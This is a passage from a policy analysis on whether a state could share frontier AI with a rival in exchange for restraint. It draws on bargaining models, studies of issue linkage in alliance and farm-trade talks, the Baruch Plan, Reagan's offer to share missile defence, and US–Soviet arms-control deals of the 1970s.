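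Handing over the weights would close the capability gap. When two countries are equally capable, one that cheats is ahead from the first day, so an agreement can last only if a small lead isn't worth much. In Gan's example where the countries also have equal compute, cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never starts. A state that sells its AI for a promise of restraint can therefore make that promise harder to enforce by handing the AI over.

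Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a five-year pause, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The dates change a great deal when these choices change. The main example assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if they race. When Gan used the simulated scenario's figures of 2.3 and 80 per cent instead, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating.

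The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, after the pause ends. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of compute and appears in every variant that starts with a window.

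### Who gains by breaking the agreement first

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model of the same temptation. Two powers have an agreement on AI, which is worth 1 to each of them. If one secretly breaks it, the other finds out and a race follows. Let y be the value of winning the race, p the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both, and q the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither power gains by defecting as long as

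y(1 − p)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and that a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. On those assumptions, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent, and they think monitoring could probably detect a violation fast enough to keep it below that limit. But if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the limit falls to 56 per cent. The model also makes defection look less attractive than it is, because it treats losing a race as no better than a catastrophe, and most governments would rather lose.

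The leader may be far enough ahead to refuse to sign such an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker power could then offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader. Under their formula, if winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so concessions worth slightly more than 0.08 would persuade it to sign. If winning is worth 2, the leader expects 1.44, and the concessions must be worth slightly more than 0.44.

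The timing of these concessions matters as much as their size. A lump sum paid at the signing can persuade the leader to join, but it gives the leader no reason to stay, because a leader that defects keeps the money. Only benefits that would stop if the leader defected count towards the 0.08 or the 0.44.

### Instalments and revocable access

The obvious remedy is to exchange in small steps. If the sharing state provides access one month at a time and the recipient pays monthly, neither can gain more than a month's worth by cheating. Powell discusses a model by Fearon that supports this. Two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner militarily stronger, so each concession leads to further demands. They never fight as long as a small piece of land brings only a small gain in strength. If a small piece brings a large gain, as a mountain pass might, bargaining can end in war.

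Model weights are indivisible, like the mountain pass, but chips, computing time and research staff can be shared in small amounts. A state that shares gradually still needs a payment at every step. In Fearon's model, the weaker state avoids war but keeps making concessions, and the other state gets all the benefit of peace. The recipient also has no reason to pay for the last step if it expects nothing more afterwards.

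An exchange based on revocable access has no last step unless the states agree on one. The sharing state can cut off a recipient that stops paying or turns inspectors away. But this power reverses the commitment problem. Once Chinese companies had built their products on an American model, the United States could threaten to withdraw it and demand a higher price. China would expect this and pay less from the start.

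Aarne and Petrie propose chips with a secure processor that controls what each chip can do. These would protect the recipient, which could run a rival's model privately on its own chips without the sharing state being able to take the model back. The recipient could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. It would be more willing to pay in advance, but the sharing state would lose its means of enforcing any later payment. A licence that expires unless the sharing state renews it would restore that means, but the recipient would again have to worry about losing the model, so the two states have to decide which of them will carry the risk.

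### Escrow and exchanged hostages

If the only problem is that the recipient may stop paying, the recipient can deposit the whole sum with a third party before it receives the model. This works if it can raise the money all at once. A state cannot deposit ten years of inspections or military restraint, but it can pledge something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its promise.

Patell and Guest examine such deposits for the United States, as a way to back a promise not to use powerful AI against other countries' survival. They find three difficulties, which would apply to a recipient as well:

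- **When to return the deposit.** A state can behave well until it gets its property back and break the promise the next day.
- **How large it should be.** Advanced AI might make a country so rich that a sum that seems enormous today would no longer matter to it.
- **How to protect it.** A state strong enough to break the promise may also be strong enough to seize the deposit.

For the first difficulty, they suggest that a country could deposit many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it keeps its promise. If the country broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. For the third difficulty, they suggest that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices a violation, which would force the offender to attack two targets at once.

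Two rivals could also do without a third party if each held something the other values. In one of Aarne and Petrie's schemes, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding an operating licence. They don't expect states to use this power often. It is meant to give the weaker side leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. Finke considers a similar arrangement, in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but cautiously assumes that it won't exist. In that case, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

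### Notice periods

Finke proposes a five-year agreement to limit the compute used to train AI models. The parties could then extend it by two years, and a state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. With that notice period, the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

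Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons required six months' notice, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

Notice helps against a state that leaves openly, but a state that cheats won't give any. In an AI-sharing deal, the value of notice also depends on what the recipient was given. If the recipient has revocable access, the sharing state can use the four months to prepare to shut it off. If the recipient has the weights, it can give notice, stop paying when the period ends and keep the model. Finke's five-year term is longer than any period in Gan's examples, although Finke assumes a cap on training compute, which would still let AI improve, while Gan assumes a complete stop.

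### Promises by a state that may become too strong to punish

All these remedies assume that somebody can still punish the offender. Patell and Guest ask how a state could make its promises believable if AI might put it beyond punishment. They write about the United States, but a state that shares AI would face the same question about a recipient strengthened by that AI.

In the models, a lasting promise faces two obstacles. First, power shifts, so a penalty that deters a state today may not deter it once it is dominant. Second, intentions change. Great power may alter the aims of those who hold it, and new leaders take office, so even a sincere promise by one president is weak evidence of what a later one will do.

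Some common ways of showing good faith fail here. An expensive gesture doesn't prove that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state would make the same gesture. It has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. Public promises are meant to hold because leaders can be punished for breaking them, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. Deposits work better, if the state can make them large enough, because breaking the promise then brings a material loss.

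The strongest assurance would be to make the harmful act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. Patell and Guest also note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that produces the refusals. A state that gives away a model's weights therefore can't rely on restrictions trained into the model.

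Patell and Guest conclude that a state will struggle to make a credible promise of restraint if everyone is certain it will become dominant. A credible promise is easier to make when rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the state will achieve it and whether it would abuse it. The promise then only has to make rivals confident enough not to attack, and it may only have to last until they catch up. Aarne and Petrie expect the weaker side to lose bargaining power as the technological gap grows, so it has reason to press for binding guarantees early, while it can still offer or withhold something the leader wants.

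## What studies of many negotiations find about linkage

In the bargaining models, adding an issue can make a deal possible or prevent one. Political scientists have compared many real negotiations to find out how often it helps. The main studies cover military alliances in Europe before 1945 and American attempts to open farm markets in Japan and the European Union (EU).

### Why researchers need the talks that failed

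A study of treaties alone can't show how often linkage fails, because of a selection problem: it leaves out the negotiations that collapsed. For example, a researcher might find 50 alliance treaties, 10 of which include trade concessions. Governments might have offered such concessions in only 10 negotiations, all of which succeeded, or in 40, of which 30 collapsed. Linkage would look much less effective in the second case, but the 50 treaties would be the same.

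Counting the failures doesn't fully solve the problem, because governments choose when to offer linkage. Linkage will look more effective than it is if they add trade terms to alliances they would have signed anyway, and less effective than it is if they save such offers for talks close to collapse.

The bias can be large in either direction. Suppose an offer always raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, and that without an offer, easy talks succeed 80 per cent of the time and hard talks 30 per cent. If governments make offers in all the easy talks and none of the hard ones, the success rate is 100 per cent with an offer and 30 per cent without, an apparent gain of 70 points. If they make offers in all the hard talks and none of the easy ones, the rates are 50 and 80 per cent, and linkage appears to lower the chance of agreement by 30 points.

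An offer to link issues can also do harm. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that the other side may take it as a sign of weakness.

### European alliance talks

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, dealt with the selection problem by adding failed talks to an existing database of alliance treaties. Because failed talks leave no treaty, Poast drew the evidence for them from published diplomatic histories. The collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each with at least one European power, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

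An offer of trade cooperation or foreign aid counted as linkage, because states usually negotiate these separately from alliances. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain would help only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. In 1877 the British prime minister, Beaconsfield, sought an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia and asked how much money it wanted, but that attempt also failed.

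Poast's main test covers the years from 1860, when free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy. It matches each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compares their outcomes. Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates the effect at 36 percentage points.

That figure is probably too high. Historians may not have recorded every trade offer made in talks that failed, and each missing offer makes linkage look more successful than it was. With an allowance for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with the data is 23 points, and the true effect could be much smaller.

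Economic offers were also rare, appearing in only 20 of the 308 negotiations, 12 of them offers of trade and eight of aid. Some of the trade offers date from before 1860, so the main estimate uses at most 11. If one of those negotiations had ended differently, the success rate for trade offers would have changed by at least nine percentage points. The eight aid offers are the closest in the data to a cash side payment, but the 36-point estimate is for trade.

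The same method gives the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. One explanation is that governments didn't yet value open trade and suspected Britain's motives for promoting it. If so, linkage works only when the other side wants what is offered. But this estimate rests on even fewer offers, and governments may have made those offers mainly when talks were already going badly.

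Matching can correct only for differences that the researcher has measured. For the earlier period, these included the size of the smallest participant's armed forces, whether the states were neighbours, and whether there was a major crisis, but not how well the states' war plans fitted together. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum on international security, Poast later argued in a book on alliance talks that such talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom to fight and how, and to fail when they disagree and have attractive alternatives. States that agree on a common enemy may also be more willing to discuss trade, so a shared war plan could explain part of the apparent effect of linkage.

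### Whether linked trade makes allies more reliable

Linkage might also help an agreement last by giving each party more to lose if it breaks its word. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Poland between the world wars is a standard example. Promising to defend a buffer state is risky because either rival may invade it to stop the other from taking it first.

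Poast compared buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions to those in other alliance arrangements. The states with trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, avoided invasion and occupation more often, and faced fewer attacks from third parties. Poast reasoned that if linkage can make promises to such vulnerable states more credible, it should work in nearly any setting.

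The results fit the idea that a continuing benefit gives an ally a reason to keep its promise. But a state that already does a lot of business with a buffer state has its own reasons to defend it and is also more likely to want trade terms in the treaty. The trade provisions could therefore reflect a strong commitment rather than cause it. The drop in attacks by third parties may likewise be a response to the ally's obvious commercial interest rather than to the treaty.

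These promises also differ from the ones a recipient of AI would make. An ally promises to defend its partner, whereas China would promise the United States to limit its own use of the technology.

### Farm trade and package deals

Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied a much larger set of linked negotiations, drawn from American talks on farm trade between 1970 and 1999. The data include 153 cases involving Japan and 114 involving the EU, where each case is one commodity, such as beef, in one negotiation. Davis recorded whether each case ended in no, minor or major liberalization, so the data include talks that changed nothing.

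Davis rated the strength of the link between farm issues and other issues from 0 to 3. Talks about farm goods alone scored 0, and loosely connected talks on several sectors scored 1. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) scored 2, because it covered many sectors but let countries pick which of its agreements to join. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) scored 3, because countries had to accept or reject the whole package. A few legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods also scored 3.

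Davis then estimated how much each feature of a negotiation changed the chance of major liberalization, holding the other features at their averages. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. GATT is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

| Change in the negotiation | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
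| From no linkage to strong linkage | +70 (45 to 86) | +41 (16 to 62) |
| A GATT panel rules against the policy | +66 (49 to 78) | No significant effect |
| The parties settle a GATT complaint before a ruling | No significant effect | +24 (0 to 47) |
| From no American threat to a strong one | +38 (9 to 62) | No significant effect |

Strong linkage is the only item in the table with a clear effect on both Japan and the EU. The published article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), reached the same conclusion about linkage from the same three decades of talks and used case studies to trace how linkage changed the politics within each government.

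Davis argues that a package deal draws exporters into lobbying over farm trade. Farmers in Japan and Europe had always lobbied hard against imports, while manufacturers had little reason to oppose them. Once the Uruguay Round tied farm trade to industrial goods and services, manufacturers could lose their own gains if the farm talks failed. When the head of GATT produced a single draft agreement in December 1991, Japanese exporters endorsed it at once and urged their government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan eventually opened its rice market in part. In the 1998 talks among Asia-Pacific countries, by contrast, each government could choose its own pace in each sector. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and Japan refused to make even a small concession on fish.

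The estimates are less secure than 267 cases would suggest, because the cases are not all independent. About 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones come from the Uruguay Round, a single negotiation whose general rules applied to many commodities at once. The estimated effect of strong linkage therefore comes largely from comparing the Uruguay Round with the other cases. Davis controlled for economic growth, government budgets and American threats, but any other feature that set this round apart could account for some of the effect.

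The estimated effect also depends on what else is in the model. In the Japanese data, the coefficient on linkage was 0.72 when the model included GATT rulings. It fell to 0.33 when Davis replaced rulings with early settlements, but was still statistically significant.

Even if the estimates are right, this kind of linkage might not compensate a state that shares AI for a loss of power relative to its rival. It works by bringing in groups that gain from the deal and can outweigh those that lose. American exporters might press for an AI agreement that opened Chinese markets to them, and Congress might approve it for that reason, even if it left the United States weaker relative to China.

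### What experiments can add

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who receives which offer. The most relevant laboratory work uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people turn down a small share, giving up money to stop the other player from getting more.

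Grieco's formula, in which k is a player's sensitivity to the gap, predicts this behaviour. A player offered a share s of the money gains s and falls behind by 1 − 2s, so the player accepts only if

s ≥ k / (1 + 2k)

At k = 1 the smallest acceptable share is a third, and at k = 4 it is 44 per cent. If concern for the gap is the only motive, a player who rejects a fifth of the money must have a k above one third. But people may also reject a low offer because they find it insulting, and the game can't easily separate the two motives. The game also uses cash, which always closes the gap between the players, so it can't show how a government would respond to money that may not restore a lost lead in AI.

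Researchers could test whether voters would support such a deal by describing the same AI-sharing agreement to different groups and varying what the rival gives in return, such as cash, inspections or lower tariffs. No published survey experiment appears to have done this, so the plausible idea that voters would object more to cash than to concessions on another issue remains untested for AI.

### From allies and farm goods to AI

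Poast argues that the alliance results apply more widely because few negotiations have higher stakes. Before 1945, a European state that chose the wrong ally could lose its independence. If linkage helped there, it might also help where less is at risk. But allies usually want each other to be strong, at least against a common enemy, so in Grieco's terms their k toward each other is low and could even be negative. The United States would be sharing AI with the country it is most worried about, so China's gain would be one of the drawbacks.

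The farm talks have the same limitation. Japan and most EU members were American allies, so American officials did not have to worry that beef exports would strengthen a military rival. Both sets of data show that governments can trade concessions across unrelated issues, but neither measures how much compensation a state would want for strengthening a rival.

None of the samples includes a good that the recipient can copy and keep. An ally can withhold its army if its partner breaks the trade terms, and a country can restore its import quotas if another stops cooperating. The evidence on linkage therefore applies better to AI access that the sharing state can cut off than to model weights, which it can't take back.

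## When nuclear and missile-defence leaders offered to share

After the Second World War, the United States twice offered the Soviet Union a strategic technology that a rival could have copied and kept, and the Soviet Union accepted neither offer. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand atomic energy, including its own know-how, to an international authority. From 1985 President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles.

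### What the United States would give up in 1946

Two of the American government's senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that they thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could keep the United States safe after that. Their thinking shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

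Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and inspect and license all others (full speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, one run by anyone else would be an unmistakable sign of cheating.

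In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. It would do this only after the member states had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and fixed punishments for violations. The five great powers would also have to give up their Security Council veto over punishing violators.

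The authority would have held the technology itself, rather than handing it to the Soviet Union, and would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Countries could have leased "denatured" nuclear material from it. Denaturing was meant to make the material harder to use in a bomb, but Baruch warned that the public overestimated this safeguard.

### Who would have to act first

Baruch wanted the plan to take effect in stages and left the details to the authority's charter, but he described the general order:

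1. During the talks, the United States would release only what other countries needed to understand its proposals.
2. Once the states had ratified the treaty and created the authority, the United States would give it the further information it needed to do its work.
3. As one of its first tasks, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
4. The United States would hand over control of its own atomic activities as each stage required.
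5. When the whole system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

The Acheson–Lilienthal proposals, in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), had also included at least four points at which the United States would release information.

The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit surveyors and inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If the process had stopped halfway, the Americans would have kept their weapons and known where Soviet uranium was.

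The United States had its own reason to want controls first. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. Once the basic knowledge had spread and the authority had built plants abroad, a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Carrying out the plan would therefore have left other states less time to respond.

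Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order a few days later. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow describes Gromyko's proposal as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks (Smith, 1946). Only the United States had stocks to destroy, so it would have lost its advantage before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

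The United States was willing to give up its atomic monopoly in exchange for international control, and the Soviet Union said it wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they could not agree on who would make concessions first.

Concern for relative gains makes it harder to settle who goes first, even when the completed exchange would leave the gap between the two states' gains unchanged. Suppose each state can make a concession that leaves it 4 units worse off and the other 7 units better off. If both do so, each gains 3. If only one does, it loses 4 and the other gains 7. A state that ignores the gap will go first if it thinks the other is at least 57 per cent likely to follow. Under Grieco's formula, where k measures concern for relative gains, a state with a k of 1 needs a probability of 83 per cent, and one with a k of 4 needs 94 per cent.

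Smaller steps would have reduced this risk. For example, the United States could have dismantled a few bombs each time the authority took over a group of Soviet mines. Baruch's plan shared information and introduced controls in stages, but the United States would not give up its bombs until the control system was working.

### The vote and the dispute over American motives

Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July 1946. The Russian outlet Nuremberg.media, in *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), emphasises the voting rules. The new body would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States could count on a majority.

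On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission stopped work in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test.

Historians disagree about whether the United States meant the offer seriously. Sceptics think it wrote terms that it knew the Soviet Union would refuse. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) gives a partisan version of this view, claiming that the United States was counting on a long monopoly and sabotaged the commission's work. Bush and Conant's forecast is evidence that the offer was serious, because a country that expects to lose its lead within four years has good reason to trade it while it is still worth something. But Bush and Conant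 were only two scientists giving advice, and other officials may have expected the monopoly to last longer.

Soviet motives are in doubt too. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

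The terms alone can't settle the dispute. The United States would have wanted inspection before disarmament whether it was sincere or hoped for a refusal. The Soviet Union would have asked for disarmament first whether it wanted a ban or only time to build its own bombs.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use its defences to stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Reagan offered to share the technology to calm this fear. The offer was a kind of side payment, meant to make SDI acceptable to the Soviet Union.

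Reagan made the offer in person to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Reagan said that whoever developed a workable defence would share it, and he invited Soviet scientists to visit American laboratories to see that the research was defensive. Gorbachev would agree to open laboratories only if the two countries first banned space weapons. He also questioned Reagan's sincerity, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

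The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records the more detailed terms that Reagan gave his officials at a meeting in June 1986. Both countries would continue their research, and each would invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles. Each would share its system after the tests showed that it worked.

American officials had not worked out how to do this. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had suggested putting space-based defences under joint American and Soviet control. In July 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, told Reagan that an interagency study had found joint control unsuitable (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Depending on the design, the Soviet Union might be able to get around the defence secretly or learn enough to develop countermeasures.

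Officials planned to study other methods, from sharing research results to sharing the technology of whole systems. But they had also required that any method protect American intelligence sources, resist countermeasures and be consistent with American policy on technology transfer. The more useful a method was to Soviet engineers, the harder it would be to meet these requirements.

### What Reagan and Gorbachev discussed at Reykjavik

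The two leaders met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. The next morning he argued that the United States would share out of self-interest. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records him saying that the technology would threaten nobody if everyone had it.

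In exchange, the Soviet Union would have to accept continued work on SDI alongside deep missile cuts. Under the last American proposal, both countries would stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for ten years but continue the research, development and testing it allowed. They would eliminate their ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 and could then deploy defences. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of space-based defences to laboratories for those ten years, and the talks ended without agreement on this point.

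The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) reproduces both written proposals that Reagan made on the last afternoon. They give dates for the missile cuts but don't mention sharing, although a proposal he had sent in July was still open.

Gorbachev had dismissed the offer the day before. He said he could not take Reagan seriously on sharing, because the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

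The reply is better known in other wordings. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) refers to "milking machines". Anatoly Adamishin, a former Soviet deputy foreign minister, recalls the reply as "dairy equipment" in *Reykjavik Summit* (Perry, Adamishin and colleagues, 2016).

### Why the promise was not believable

Since about 1950, the United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Gorbachev treated these restrictions as evidence of how the United States would handle far more valuable technology.

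Grieco's formula shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a sale of machinery would bring the United States 1 unit and the Soviet Union 2. If the United States refuses because of the gap, its k must be above 1. Suppose also that missile defence would bring the Soviet Union 10 units. With a k above 1, the United States would share it without compensation only if it gained more than 5 units itself. Reagan's appeal to self-interest amounted to a claim that the United States would gain at least that much.

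The inference isn't certain, because the United States might have had different aims in the two cases. *The Reagan Presidency*, a chapter in a history of the Cold War, reports that a directive Reagan signed in January 1983 told the government to contain and over time reverse Soviet expansion. Withholding machinery served that aim by keeping the Soviet economy weak. The same government could still have believed that a shared defence would make nuclear war less likely. But Gorbachev could observe the embargo, while he had only Reagan's word that the United States would share its defence.

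Reagan would not have been the one to keep the promise, either. *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, a June 1986 briefing for him published by the US State Department, acknowledged that his administration could not complete the programme. Any decision to deploy a defence was several years away, and Reagan had to leave office in January 1989. This created a commitment problem, because a later president could refuse to share the technology and the Soviet Union would have no way to enforce the promise.

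The Soviet Union may not have wanted the technology much. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Gorbachev's scientists had told him that multiple warheads and decoys could defeat a missile defence cheaply. Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build one. A share in the system was therefore weak compensation for letting the United States continue with it.

Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had simply accepted Reagan's offer, the United States would have come under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its own military and foreign-policy establishment. Accepting would have tested Reagan's sincerity, but Gorbachev would have had to drop his demand that the research stay in laboratories. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Less than three weeks later, Soviet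 leaders were prepared to allow some testing outside laboratories, though not in space, but the chance of a deal had passed.

### How the two offers compare with sharing AI

| | Baruch Plan | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | The United States, which had the only atomic bombs | The United States, though it had no working system |
| What it wanted in return | International ownership, inspection and no veto over punishment | Soviet acceptance of SDI and deep missile cuts |
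| Who had to move first | The Soviet Union would open up to inspectors before the Americans gave up their bombs | Both would cut missiles, but the United States would share only after successful tests |
| Whether anyone could withdraw the technology | The authority could stop leasing material, but nobody could take back the knowledge | The United States could not take back designs it had handed over |

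An American offer to share AI with China would face the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it released a model, and China would want the model before it admitted inspectors. If the United States promised advanced AI later while refusing to sell ordinary chips now, Chinese leaders would also have good reason to doubt the offer, as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

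The main technical difference is that an AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb. A country that learned how to make a bomb in 1946 still needed uranium, large plants and years of work, which gave other countries time to react. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and a recipient with enough chips can use them at once. Chips and data centres are more like uranium and plants, because they are physical, expensive and hard to build. An authority like the one Baruch proposed could therefore control data centres more easily than weights.

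In other ways, an offer to share AI would be easier to believe than Reagan's. The recipient could test a finished model before giving anything in return, whereas Gorbachev had to judge a system that didn't exist. The two sides could also start with revocable access, so neither would have to take a large first step.

The American government owned its atomic bombs and directed the missile-defence programme, but private companies own the leading American AI models. A president who promised one of these models to China would have to persuade, pay or compel its owner to share it. Chinese concessions to the American government would not necessarily compensate the company. For example, inspection rights in China might make the United States safer, but they would not replace the revenue the company lost to Chinese competitors.

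An AI lead may not last long enough for this kind of negotiation. Baruch's commission took six and a half months to vote on his plan, and Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months.

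## What arms-control packages bought and how long they held

Neither the Baruch Plan nor Reagan's offer to share missile defence led to an exchange, so the evidence on whether rivals deliver what they promise comes from later arms-control bargains. In some, the United States and the Soviet Union traded concessions across several issues. In others, one state paid another to give up weapons, weapons material or the means of making it.

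### Kissinger's linkage and the agreements of 1972

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, while Soviet leaders wanted arms agreements and trade. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tied progress on arms and trade to Soviet behaviour elsewhere, a policy they called linkage.

The policy seemed to succeed in 1972. At a summit in Moscow that May, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on strategic missile launchers. In October they signed a trade agreement in which the United States promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, meaning tariffs as low as those on most other countries' goods. The Soviet Union promised to pay $722 million towards its debts from the Second World War, but all except $48 million depended on it receiving the lower tariffs.

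Linkage did less to change Soviet policy on Vietnam. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet arms. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had expected Nixon's need for a successful summit to restrain him, according to the National Security Archive, but Nixon bombed North Vietnam and mined its harbours shortly before the summit. Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these events threatened everything the two governments had built in private talks. The Soviet leaders went ahead with the summit anyway.

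Cancelling it would have deprived either government of agreements it wanted, so neither carried out the threat that linkage implied. A state that shares AI would have the same difficulty carrying out a threat if it came to depend on what it received in return.

### The trade deal that Jackson–Vanik ended

Congress had to approve the lower tariffs, and it linked them to emigration. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, concerned mainly with Soviet Jews, proposed denying most-favoured-nation status and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Kissinger now had to bargain with Jackson as well as with Moscow. He and Jackson reached an informal agreement in October 1974, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

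Under this agreement, the Soviet Union would let more people leave and would receive the lower tariffs for an 18-month trial. According to Jackson, President Gerald Ford had promised that he would not hesitate to withdraw the lower tariffs during the trial if he was dissatisfied with Soviet conduct. Jackson's account appears in *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA.

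Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had already objected in a letter to Kissinger. Moscow published the letter in December, while Congress was debating the bill. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and on 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. In JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, Jackson calls the decision an "egregious" breach of good faith.

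The Soviet Union did not get the lower tariffs, and the United States never received the conditional part of the war debt. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed.

Emigration may not have been the only reason for the Soviet refusal. Congress had asked more of the Soviet Union while also limiting government loans to it to $300 million over four years. JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* reports that Vanik denied that emigration had caused the break. But when American politicians discussed raising the loan limit to $1 billion, a Soviet diplomat confirmed to Kissinger that this would not be enough if the rest of the law stayed in place.

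Publicity made the concession even harder to make. Before the law passed, the Soviet Union had let tens of thousands of people leave without admitting that it did so for trade. Once the law openly tied trade to emigration, letting people leave looked like submitting to a foreign legislature.

### Taking missile defence out of the package

In the 1980s the Soviet Union insisted on linking cuts in nuclear missiles to limits on SDI, Reagan's missile-defence programme. This linkage delayed a deal on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

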